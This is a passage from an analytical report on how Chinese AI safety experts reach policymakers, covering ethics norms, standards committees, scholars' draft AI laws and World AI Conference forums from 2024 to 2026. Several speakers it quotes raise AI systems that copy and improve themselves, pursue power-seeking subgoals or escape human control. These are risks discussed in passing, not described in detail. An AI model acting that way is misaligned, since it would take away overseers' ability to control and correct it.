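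Zeng has the most official posts, many of them international. He served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, briefed the Security Council and contributed to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In China, he is a member of the committee that Xue chaired, and he works for the city government as head of Beijing-AISI.

Zeng also has a platform at the World Internet Conference, where in November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge presented a report with contributions from about 40 experts. They proposed international emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, including suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models. Concordia AI thought the report could shape the CAC's views because the conference has close ties to the regulator. But it found that the official summaries of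 the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

### Human control in the 2021 ethical norms

Ministries also ask expert committees to draft documents for them. Members' names and the finished text are usually public, but the discussions are not. The clearest case in AI safety is the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence", which the science ministry's AI governance committee wrote with Xue as chair and published in 2021.

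The norms include a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Some Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s, and Singer and colleagues regard this document as the first significant sign of those worries in policy. The committee's phrase is about people controlling the AI system itself, whereas Sheehan thought, based on context, that the leaders' older call for "controllable" AI was about national security and sovereign control over the technology. On that reading, an AI system built on Chinese chips by an obedient Chinese company would count as "controllable" even if its operators could not stop it.

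How the sentence got into the text is unknown. Xue's later writing makes him a plausible sponsor, but he signed the IDAIS statements and the *Science* article two or more years afterwards, and another member may have suggested the sentence. The ministry was at least willing to publish it, though this committed it to little because the norms gave no regulator new power over companies.

The CAC also did not turn the sentence into a rule when it regulated algorithms and deepfakes over the next two years. The 2023 reorganisation then weakened the science ministry, which had backed the norms.

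The idea that AI should remain under human control survived among legal scholars. In 2024, a group centred on the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) published a draft AI law, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. Its Article 9, the "Principle of Human Intervention", would oblige developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audits. Such a duty is much easier to enforce than a general call for control, but the draft has no legal force.

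In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions made ethics review compulsory. Their measures require universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees examine AI projects before they begin, with a further expert review for certain high-risk projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The norms may have helped lead to these measures. But approval at the outset does not keep the finished system under human control, so five years after Xue's committee published its sentence, the nearest binding rule covers a different stage of the work.

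### Seats on a standards committee

The standards committee TC260 offers experts a more practical way to reach officials. On 20 March 2026 it announced an AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9. Until then, a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies had handled most of the committee's AI safety work.

Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the group. Its four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results, Concordia AI reported.

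Four days later TC260 published its priorities for the year:

- classifying AI applications by security level;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- services that imitate human companions;
- the safety of AI agents;
- guardrails, the safeguards that block harmful behaviour;
- data security and personal information.

No item on the list is specifically about AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, although work on agents and guardrails could cover part of both. The list is a better guide to what members would be drafting that year than Zhou's speech, in which he told them what he thought they should prepare for.

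The two come closest on agents. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. It mostly concerns near-term problems such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends limits on autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms". An engineer applying the 2021 sentence about human control would want much the same measures.

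Concordia AI, an organisation outside the state that openly worries about catastrophic risk, joined WG9 that spring and now works alongside the official testers. Membership matters more while the CAC prefers standards to new binding rules, as Geopolitechs believes it does. Outsiders can see who leads the group and what it plans to write, but usually not who proposed a clause or had one removed.

### Scholars' draft laws

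Legal scholars have lobbied in public by publishing draft laws. In 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law, and that August a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) released its own complete draft. DigiChina brought together foreign specialists to analyse it within days. Three more groups have since published drafts.

| Group | Versions | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
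| CASS, led by Zhou Hui | 1.0 (August 2023), 2.0 (April 2024), 3.0 (March 2025), outline of 4.0 (2026) | Licences for high-risk uses; protection for whistleblowers; in the 4.0 outline, duties to prevent catastrophic crises |
| CUPL, led by Zhang Linghan | Draft of 2024 | Human supervision and audits |
| Nanjing University, led by Chen Kun | 1.0 (April 2026) | A short basic law with prohibited and high-risk uses, leaving details to later rules |
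| Zhejiang University | 1.0 (October 2026) | Protection of users' rights; lighter burdens on companies |

The CASS drafts have gone furthest in addressing frontier risk. Version 3.0 would protect employees who report serious dangers or reveal that a company has deliberately distorted a safety assessment. The outline of version 4.0 covers the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large models on which other products run. Developers would have to monitor and assess these risks, and take technical measures against catastrophes that might result from loss of control or from one failure setting off others. The outline also extends these duties to agents.

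In a late 2025 essay, Zhou Hui went further, arguing that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He called this a "safety valve". He also conceded that Chinese lawyers did not agree that the country then needed a comprehensive AI law.

The CUPL group addressed the same dangers in 2026, with an article that called for warning mechanisms, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Many of the guest experts CUPL had invited had also helped write the CASS draft, so the two leading groups' similar conclusions are partly the work of the same people and carry less weight than independent agreement would.

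The newer drafts focus less on catastrophe. Nanjing's is 13 pages long, while the older two are about 30 pages each. It classes an AI activity as high-risk if its capacity for mass dissemination, automated decisions or "social mobilization", among other things, could set off systemic risk. Some of that vocabulary comes directly from the CAC's rules on online content. Zhejiang's draft covers everyday legal questions, such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission and who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes. Scholars quoted in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) say it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

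By the time the Zhejiang draft appeared, judges had begun to settle some of those questions without a new law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on AI disputes, covering liability, the use of people's likenesses and proof of where training data came from. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) explains that the court relied on existing statutes and created no new kind of liability. This weakens the case for a general law on ordinary harms, since a court can already award damages to an illustrator, for example. The case for Zhou's safety valve remains, because a court cannot suspend a training run on the grounds that scientists think the model may become dangerous.

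The government has not said which approach it prefers. In May 2026 the State Council's legislative plan called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The plan of the legislature's Standing Committee, published the same day, listed the subject among preparatory projects, to be taken up when circumstances allow, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The experts the newspaper consulted advised giving prominence to innovation and development. Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026) reports that a vice minister of justice promised later that month to speed up the work.

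Two articles in state media argued in April that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that passing one was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Zhang Linghan had earlier been more hopeful in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, arguing that the legislative approach was evolving and had not stalled, and that the state could add AI provisions to other laws as it revised them, such as the road traffic law, according to AI Safety in China. This is a sensible way to regulate assisted driving, but no existing law is an obvious place for rules on frontier models.

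### Proposals, internal reports and closed rooms

Members of the legislature and of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the top political advisory body, can submit proposals to the government. A scholar who is not a member can persuade a member to submit one. The department responsible must answer a proposal but does not have to act on it. The texts often become public because members like to publicise them.

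A member's remarks to the press carry no such obligation. In the January 2026 People's Daily Online article *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, Zhang Yi, a member of the advisory conference, praised China's emerging rules for controlling risks while leaving room for trial and error, but did not request any new policy.

Confidential internal reports (内参, *neican*) can reach much more powerful readers. Universities, think tanks and state media write them for officials, and a leader who finds one useful may write an instruction on it for subordinates. This may be the most effective way for a scholar to change policy quickly, but outsiders seldom learn of a report unless its author mentions it. Chinese universities often reward scholars whose reports win a leader's comment, which gives authors a reason to mention their successes and keep quiet about the rest.

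Regulators also publish experts' commentaries on their websites, usually to explain a new rule. Since the rule is normally finished by then, a commentary shows whom the regulator trusts to defend it. The scholar may also have helped draft the rule, but the commentary does not prove it.

Party and academic journals give scholars more room to make proposals. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by the party's main newspaper, that existential risks from AI belonged on the national security agenda. He suggested a coordinating institution and mentioned the American AI safety institute as a possible model. CnAISDA debuted six days after his essay appeared, too soon for the essay to have caused it. Lu may have known it was coming, or he may have held a view that was already popular among Chinese experts.

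Some writers have helped draft government plans. Xu Ye, who works at a think tank directly under the science ministry, took part in drafting the 2017 AI plan and several Five-Year Plans. In March 2025 Xu and colleagues warned that AI could help people design toxins or plan biological attacks, and recommended that China register the institutions and staff who work with dual-use technologies. A proposal from someone with that experience has a better chance than most of reaching the officials who write the next plan, though there is no evidence that this one did.

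Closed workshops and private meetings let officials ask questions they would not ask in public. Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during his 2025 visit to Shanghai. The organisers of CnAISDA's closed workshop in July 2026 published the subjects of several talks. Outsiders can learn from such accounts who spoke, and sometimes about what, but very little about how officials responded.

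### Whom officials choose to hear

Officials decide who gives the lectures and who sits on the committees. If they invite people they already agree with, the experts' advice will match the government's policy even when it has had no effect. Safety experts also compete for officials' attention with people who have other priorities, including AI developers. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese developers' success gave leaders new confidence, and they invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster.

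Events can also prompt officials and experts to act at the same time. In early 2026 the agent software OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning on 5 February, and CNCERT issued another in mid-March, shortly before TC260 announced WG9. Experts had worked on agent safety before OpenClaw became popular, and 13 Chinese companies had signed commitments on it in early February. That preparation probably helped the agencies respond, but the alarm over OpenClaw would have pushed them towards standards for agents even without advice from experts.

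Shared phrases are also weak evidence of influence. Xue led the drafting of a 2024 paper that described AI safety as a global public good. At the study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI could be a global public good. If Xi's speechwriters borrowed the phrase from Xue, they left out "safety", the word that mattered most to Xue.

According to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policymaking. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that the CnAISDA group may be affecting how China's leaders think. Both views are hard to refute because the channels are secret, but a distinctive proposal would be easier to trace than a general concern. One example is Zhou Hui's safety valve, which would let the State Council suspend AI development. Many people could have told Xi that AI carries risks, but few have publicly asked for such a power. Zhou would have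 a strong claim to have influenced a future law if it contained that power, with strict conditions like those he describes.

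## The safety forums at the World AI Conference, 2024 to 2026

Most of what Chinese experts tell officials stays private, but many of them speak publicly every July at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. WAIC is mainly a trade fair, where companies show chips, chatbots and robots. Universities, companies and government bodies also hold more than a hundred sessions of talks there, known as forums. Only a small share of these deal with AI safety and governance. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference in 2024 and 2025, and Xi Jinping attended in person in 2026.

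### Shanghai's conference

The city of Shanghai launched WAIC in 2018. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, the city's deputy mayor presented the plan to the press, and the State Council and MIIT were among the national bodies that co-hosted or approved it. City leaders still act as hosts. The notes to Sinica's podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), recorded just after the conference, call WAIC "Shanghai's baby" and contrast it with the CAC's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.

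Because the CAC has its own event, experts at WAIC speak mainly to Shanghai's leaders and to whichever ministries send people. Shanghai's leaders are still a valuable audience because the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, sits on the Politburo.

The sessions carry different amounts of authority:

- The opening ceremony and the Main Forum (主论坛) that follows it have the backing of several ministries.
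- Plenary sessions (全体会议) are also part of the official programme, but an outside institution can organise one.
- Partner forums make up most of the programme. A university, company or think tank acts as host and chooses the subject.
- Closed meetings take place on the sidelines, some of them under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it.

In DigiChina's forum on the 2026 conference, Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at New America and Johns Hopkins University, described leaders speaking in a separate building across the street from the crowded exhibition hall. Officials and academics chose their words carefully there, and companies would later study those words for guidance. A professor at a partner forum speaks with much less authority, even if a city official has opened the session.

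### 2024: the premier, a declaration and a long day of talks

No leader of Li's rank had attended WAIC before 2024. That January, Li had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI. On 4 July he gave the opening remarks in Shanghai, and Chen Jining announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The declaration covers development as well as safety. It encourages countries to set up risk-based testing and favours the United Nations as the main channel for global governance. Like other conference statements, it is not binding. China also held a ministerial roundtable with more than 30 countries, where participants discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety.

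Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, gave one of the starkest warnings of the conference when he said that people might be creating a species more powerful than themselves. The fullest discussion of such dangers took place on 5 July at Concordia AI's Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum. Concordia AI (2024) published a speaker-by-speaker account of the forum.

Zhuang Mudi, deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai city government, opened the forum. He cited the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 British summit and said the city would explore large-model testing and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now heads a Tsinghua institute, went much further, speaking of loss of control and of existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most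 kinds of intellectual work as well as people can.

Zhang wanted 10% of AI research and development to go to safety. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported a share of one third. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory explained his laboratory's "45-degree law", which its director, Zhou Bowen, also presented at the close. Under this law, capability and safety should advance at about the same rate, following the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. An auditor could check whether a company had met Zhang's or Ji's target, but checking the 45-degree law would require an agreed measure of safety, and the forum's panel on testing concluded that existing evaluations were ad hoc and insufficient.

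The researchers on another panel agreed that current alignment methods, which train models to behave as their developers intend, could not ensure safety. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted ways to detect early when an AI agent pursuing a harmless goal adopts a dangerous subgoal, such as seeking power.

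Gao Wen, the scientist who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, divided the risks of AGI into technical faults, dangers that grow as the technology advances, and ethical problems of use and misuse. One of his remedies was "controlling value orientations". The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms use almost the same phrase to refer to mainstream political values, but Gao may have meant the AI system's own goals.

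Some participants were wary of regulating too much. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholars' draft AI laws, called China a "leading follower" in AI and argued that its rules therefore had to help the technology develop while settling who is legally responsible for harm. Sheehan argued that China and the United States should cooperate through "safety in parallel", in which experts from both countries would compare practices first and their leaders could reach agreements later. Xue Lan said China was open to working with all countries and wanted a place in global discussions.

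Concordia AI's account names no speaker from a Chinese company that sells AI models. Zhang Ya-Qin had left Baidu. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models but is a government-backed body. The speakers from industry were Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of mostly American developers, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing open models.

### 2025: a plan and an official session on safety

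The next conference ran from 26 to 28 July 2025, after the Politburo's study session on AI and five months after CnAISDA was founded. The Carnegie Endowment had called the conference an "early litmus test" of how seriously China's top leaders would take frontier safety.

Li spoke at the conference again. According to the published summary of his speech, which was much like the one from 2024, he called for balancing development with safety, keeping AI under human control and helping poorer countries. Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, reported that he had discussed some of these subjects in more depth than the summary showed, but the government did not publish the full speech. Li also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation.

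WAIC then released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation. Its measures on safety were much more specific than Li's published remarks:

- risk assessments, measures against particular risks and emergency response;
- systems for testing AI, with shared platforms so that countries can recognise one another's safety tests;
- a global framework for sharing information about threats;
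- more investment in interpretability, transparency and safety research;
- traceability systems to prevent misuse;
- a compliance system for open-source AI and safety guidelines for open-source developers;
- international exchange of good practice.

The plan also supported a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both then under discussion at the United Nations. Concordia AI saw strong support for international safety measures in the plan but doubted its practical effect, because it had appeared under the conference's name rather than the central government's and specified neither a government body to carry it out nor a clear way of doing so.

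Safety was less prominent in the diplomacy. China held another ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke about inclusive development and invited countries to help design the new organisation. Risk prevention was on the agenda, but the readout did not emphasise it, and the meeting produced no immediate results.

On the first day, CnAISDA ran a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first WAIC main forum or plenary explicitly devoted to safety. Wu Wei, the executive vice mayor of Shanghai, opened it. Huo Fupeng, an NDRC official, called for international work on frontier safety research and standards, and praised the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yao and Xue took part.

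Concordia AI singled out a speech by Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT. Yu called the rapid development of AI a "double-edged sword" and warned that people could misuse advanced systems in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hinton and Bengio had given similar warnings for years, but CAICT already tests models and helps write standards, so Yu's warning could more easily become a test that companies must pass. His warning was about misuse, not AI escaping human control. At the same session, CAICT and CnAISDA released updated voluntary safety commitments for companies.

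Shanghai AI Laboratory co-organised the other plenary, on scientific frontiers, where Hinton held a public dialogue with Zhou (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC*, 2025). Zhou proposed five levels of AGI with matching safety standards. At the fourth level, a system would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields and should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to keep it safe. This approach would rely partly on a very capable system to examine itself, which offers less assurance than a human operator who can reliably stop it.

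At the Main Forum, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo in April, warned about self-improving AI in one slide of a speech about systems that understand goals and make plans. He added that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposed red lines for AI in a conversation with Harry Shum, formerly of Microsoft.

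Concordia AI again held a partner forum, on AI safety and governance. It also joined the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups in hosting a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. The Action Plan contained proposals on similar subjects, but the workshop was held under the Chatham House rule, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone who had worked on the plan attended.

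Hinton, who had also come for a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, had the best access to officials. Before the conference, he, Yao, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft, met Chen Jining. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. The readouts do not include which risks they discussed. Concordia AI thought it likely that Hinton had raised loss of control, since he talked about it so much in public that week.

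Concordia AI's safety forum at WAIC already had 11 speakers from foreign institutions in 2024. AI Frontiers described the conferences before 2025 as almost exclusively domestic and said WAIC "began to live up to its name" that year. This may be true of the exhibition, but it does not fit the safety sessions.

### 2026: Xi comes to Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi attended the conference in person for the first time, as Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. His keynote explicitly mentioned loss of control over AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization had been established the day before. The CAC published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents, and the NDRC published a plan for international cooperation on AI development. Safety experts, who had provided much of the governance news in previous years, now had to share attention with the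 government.

Agents were the theme of the year. At the smaller forums, Sacks heard speakers discuss whether agents should have legal status and be liable for harm, and how agents from different countries could work together. Some wanted every humanoid robot to have an identity number, similar to a citizen's but longer, from manufacture to disposal, so that the authorities could monitor its safety and ethics in real time. The number would help engineers study accidents and police trace a robot's movements, so the proposal concerns both safety and security.

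Tsinghua University's main forum took place on 18 July, with more than 300 people in the room and over 150,000 views online. The university's Institute for AI International Governance organised it with the International AI Governance Association and a centre of the United Nations University. The supporters included several UN agencies and the research arm of China Telecom. According to the institute's own report, *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), Xue said the question was no longer whether to govern AI but how to do it in practice.

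Much of the programme was about development. Alexander De Croo, the head of the UN Development Programme, gave the keynote on health care, education and farming. Xue presented an index that compares how well 92 countries turn computing power, data and talent into economic and social value. Two items were closer to safety. Zhu Xufeng, a Tsinghua dean, launched a framework for classifying the risks of AI agents and choosing policies to deal with them. The other item, a scheme for testing and rating intelligent cars, was the one the organisers filed under AI safety.

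CnAISDA held its closed workshop, "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure", the same evening. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three dangers: misuse, loss of control over a long period, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking as they rely on AI. He argued that countries could not make AI safe in isolation and needed open methods and tests that others could repeat.

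The Institute for AI International Governance published the subjects of the talks and the discussion, and none concerns power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. Participants may have discussed infrastructure in private, or the organisers may have chosen a topical title for a meeting about evaluation. CnAISDA published a full recording of its 2025 plenary. A closed evening lets foreign officials speak more freely, but the Chinese public learns much less from it.

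Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum had the best-known speakers on catastrophic risk. They included Bengio, Zhou and Xue, as well as Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Concordia AI listed the main subjects as open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. One of these had been the subject of a single slide by Zheng in 2025. Open weights was an awkward subject that week because the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had just announced its powerful Kimi K3 model and promised to release the weights by 27 July.

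Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, noticed more discussion in China of cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. He said in Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* that many experts at the forums feared threats were growing faster than society's defences. Alvin Wang Graylin thought the week's clearest practical proposal came from a session on cooperation over AGI. Speakers there argued that rival countries could agree on a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, a format for reporting them and thresholds for deciding which are urgent, without needing common laws. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded without trusting each other.

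Graylin and Triolo left the conference with different impressions. Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since 2025 and signs that *anquan* was beginning to cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and information control. He found that loss of control was largely absent from AI companies' priorities, though it was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Graylin and colleagues do not try to reconcile the two accounts, which probably differ because the two men talked to different people. Triolo drew mainly on the institutes' work and on safety panels, where people are likely to care about safety, and he spoke on a panel at Tsinghua's forum himself. Graylin's evidence on the companies comes from the companies themselves, so it is the better guide to their priorities.

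### Beside the exhibition

The trade fair grew between 2025 and 2026, while the number of invited experts stayed about the same. The figures for 2025 come from China Daily (2025), Concordia AI and Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2025). Those for 2026 come from Sixth Tone and two official reports, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) and *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

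| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at the exhibition | more than 800 | more than 1,100 |
| Guests or experts | more than 1,572 | 1,568 |
| Winners of a Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal | 12 | 11 |
| Forums on all subjects | more than 100 | 158 |

Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. A similar number in 2026 would have been about a tenth of all forums that year. The most common subject in 2026 was applications of AI, followed by computing power. Sixth Tone reported over 400,000 in-person visits, so the combined audience at Tsinghua's forum and CnAISDA's evening was equal to less than 0.1% of that figure. Buyers announced intended purchases worth about 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion), roughly 25% more than the year before, according to Global Times' *WAIC wraps up with $3.01 billion in expected deals* (2026).

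AI safety was more prominent at the conference than the number of forums suggests. Xi's speech and the official plenary of 2025 drew attention to it, and a few minutes at the opening ceremony reach more officials than a whole day at a partner forum. The Foreign Ministry put governance high among the achievements of the 2026 conference, but Shanghai's closing report celebrated pitches by 180 start-ups and called young entrepreneurs a "defining highlight".

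The officials who spoke about safety came mostly from bodies that promote AI or conduct diplomacy. In 2025 Concordia AI named officials from the city government, the NDRC and the science and foreign ministries, but none from the CAC. CAC officials may have sat in the audience, and the agency's 2026 initiative on agents shows it did not ignore WAIC. But experts at the safety sessions were mainly addressing officials who could not order a company to withdraw a model.

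There were also few Chinese model developers among the named speakers, though Triolo reports that major developers joined technical workshops and policy discussions in 2026. Huawei sent a vice president in charge of standards to Tsinghua's forum. Moonshot had a plain booth in the exhibition hall, where visitors could win free use of its models by following the company on social media. A vice president of MiniMax, another developer, spoke to Global Times about how openness lowers costs. This is normal at a trade fair, but it fits Graylin's impression that companies leave safety to the people who write the rules.

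### What became of the promises

The 2025 Action Plan did not assign its proposals to anyone, so no one was obliged to report on them a year later. The proposals for new international bodies fared best. The cooperation organisation that Li had suggested was set up within a year. The UN's global dialogue on AI governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the UN's scientific panel had issued its first report by then, although both depended on many governments besides China's.

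Mutual recognition of safety tests made less visible progress. It was one of the plan's more concrete ideas in 2025, and in 2026 CnAISDA's guests were still discussing how to achieve it. Several people did tell Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Shanghai AI Laboratory followed up its own ideas most clearly. Zhou had suggested red lines in 2024, with yellow lines as warnings, and the laboratory set out such lines for particular dangers in its 2025 risk framework. The city's record is harder to judge because Concordia AI's summaries of what Shanghai officials said in 2025 do not include Zhuang's plans for model testing and sandboxes.

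The closest thing to a formal review was *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* by Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), a report on developments since the Action Plan. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai issued it at a forum during the 2026 conference. The centre was itself one of the initiatives launched at the 2025 opening ceremony, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes it as "rooted in China's practical experience in AI governance", so it is not a detached judge of the plan.

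## Three readings of how much the experts matter

Foreign analysts of Chinese AI policy have often met the same experts and attended the same forums, but they disagree about what the experts have achieved. Their answers fall into three readings:

- **First reading:** experts are shaping policy. A small group has persuaded China's leaders to take catastrophic risks seriously.
- **Second reading:** the dialogue mainly serves diplomacy. The institutes and forums win China a seat in international talks and a following abroad.
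- **Third reading:** official safety still means information control, and growth comes first. Companies treat safety as whatever the regulator checks.

Few analysts hold only one of these readings. Singer, Elmgren and Guest argue for both the first and second in their 2025 paper on CnAISDA. Critics treat Matt Sheehan as a leading advocate of the first, but Sheehan warned as early as August 2024 that geopolitical competition and the pursuit of advanced technology still shaped Beijing's interest in safety.

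### Experts are shaping policy

Singer and colleagues call Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying "policy entrepreneurs", meaning people outside formal office who work to put an idea on the government's agenda. They base this largely on the order of events. Some Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic risk years before it became a policy topic. In May 2023 several Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After the British summit that November, the experts pressed for a Chinese AI safety institute.

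At its April 2025 study session, the Politburo called for risk monitoring and emergency response. Singer and colleagues concluded that the experts behind CnAISDA "may be influencing the thinking" of the leadership and preparing the ground for regulation. They added that these experts hold a minority position among policymakers, who care mostly about development.

The paper understates how much CnAISDA's focus on catastrophic risk supports this reading. By early 2025 the new AI safety institutes abroad were paying less attention to catastrophe. When France and India announced theirs that January, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA is a network like those two, but it kept the older focus on catastrophic risk. If China had wanted only to join the countries that had institutes, it could have copied the newer institutes' priorities as well as their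 structure. The founders probably cared about catastrophic risk, though that does not explain why the leaders approved the plan.

Paul Triolo went further after the 2026 World AI Conference, calling Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" in the collection by Graylin and colleagues. He took them as a signal that China's safety community deserved to be taken seriously. A leading AI safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Triolo believes China has largely settled whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions and must now decide how to divide the work among them. He does not say that any expert supplied Xi's words, so his evidence shows that the community's standing has risen, but not that the community was responsible for Xi's remarks.

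On Sheehan's more guarded view, safety had won the leaders' attention but had not yet produced a definite policy. He told the China Media Project in 2024 that leaders had stopped seeing AI governance as mainly a matter of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC, and that safety was "getting a hearing" at the top. But he thought it was still open to debate what the supervision system that the Third Plenum had called for would look like.

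Chinese experts tend to speak publicly about the risks but say little about their own influence. Brian Tse of Concordia AI came close to the first reading in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (September 2026), where he said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them.

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, has shown great faith in the effect of scientists' warnings, at least in America. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, reports that he claimed in mid-2025 that the letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. The essay calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime.

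Another explanation of the leaders' interest depends very little on the experts. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that policy swings between control and growth as China's view of its own technology and economy changes. On that account, leaders who had relaxed their grip while China lagged could worry about safety again once DeepSeek had restored their confidence, and might have done so even if nobody had lobbied them. Experts would still matter in that case, because leaders would need advice on what the policy should be, but experts would not control its timing.

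### The dialogue mainly serves diplomacy

In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The memo collects encouraging statements from China and takes them largely at face value. It quotes a vice premier warning of "reckless competition" and an ambassador comparing AI to a runaway horse. But every government statement in the memo comes from an international event or a diplomatic document. The vice premier was speaking in Davos and the ambassador at the UN Security Council. A government that used AI safety mainly to improve its position abroad would have made much the same statements.

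Singer and colleagues argue for this second reading in the same paper as the first. They think the government's backing of CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". The association's design fits that motive, since it gives China a voice in discussions outside the United Nations and imposes no requirements on Chinese developers. The same three researchers described it in AI Frontiers in October 2025 as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

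Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, made a broader version of this argument in DigiChina's forum of July 2026. She argued that decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she said, China wants credibility as a global leader, which requires addressing worries that foreigners share as well as demonstrating what its models can do. She mentioned the more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state who asked the UN for binding red lines in 2025. In her view, China has a growing incentive to reassure such people, particularly in markets that could decide whether Chinese or American AI prevails.

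Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic". She did not define the terms, but a strategic shift would presumably last, while an opportunistic one would fade once it stopped benefiting China. In both cases the motive is China's position in the world, and she gives the warnings of Chinese scientists almost no role.

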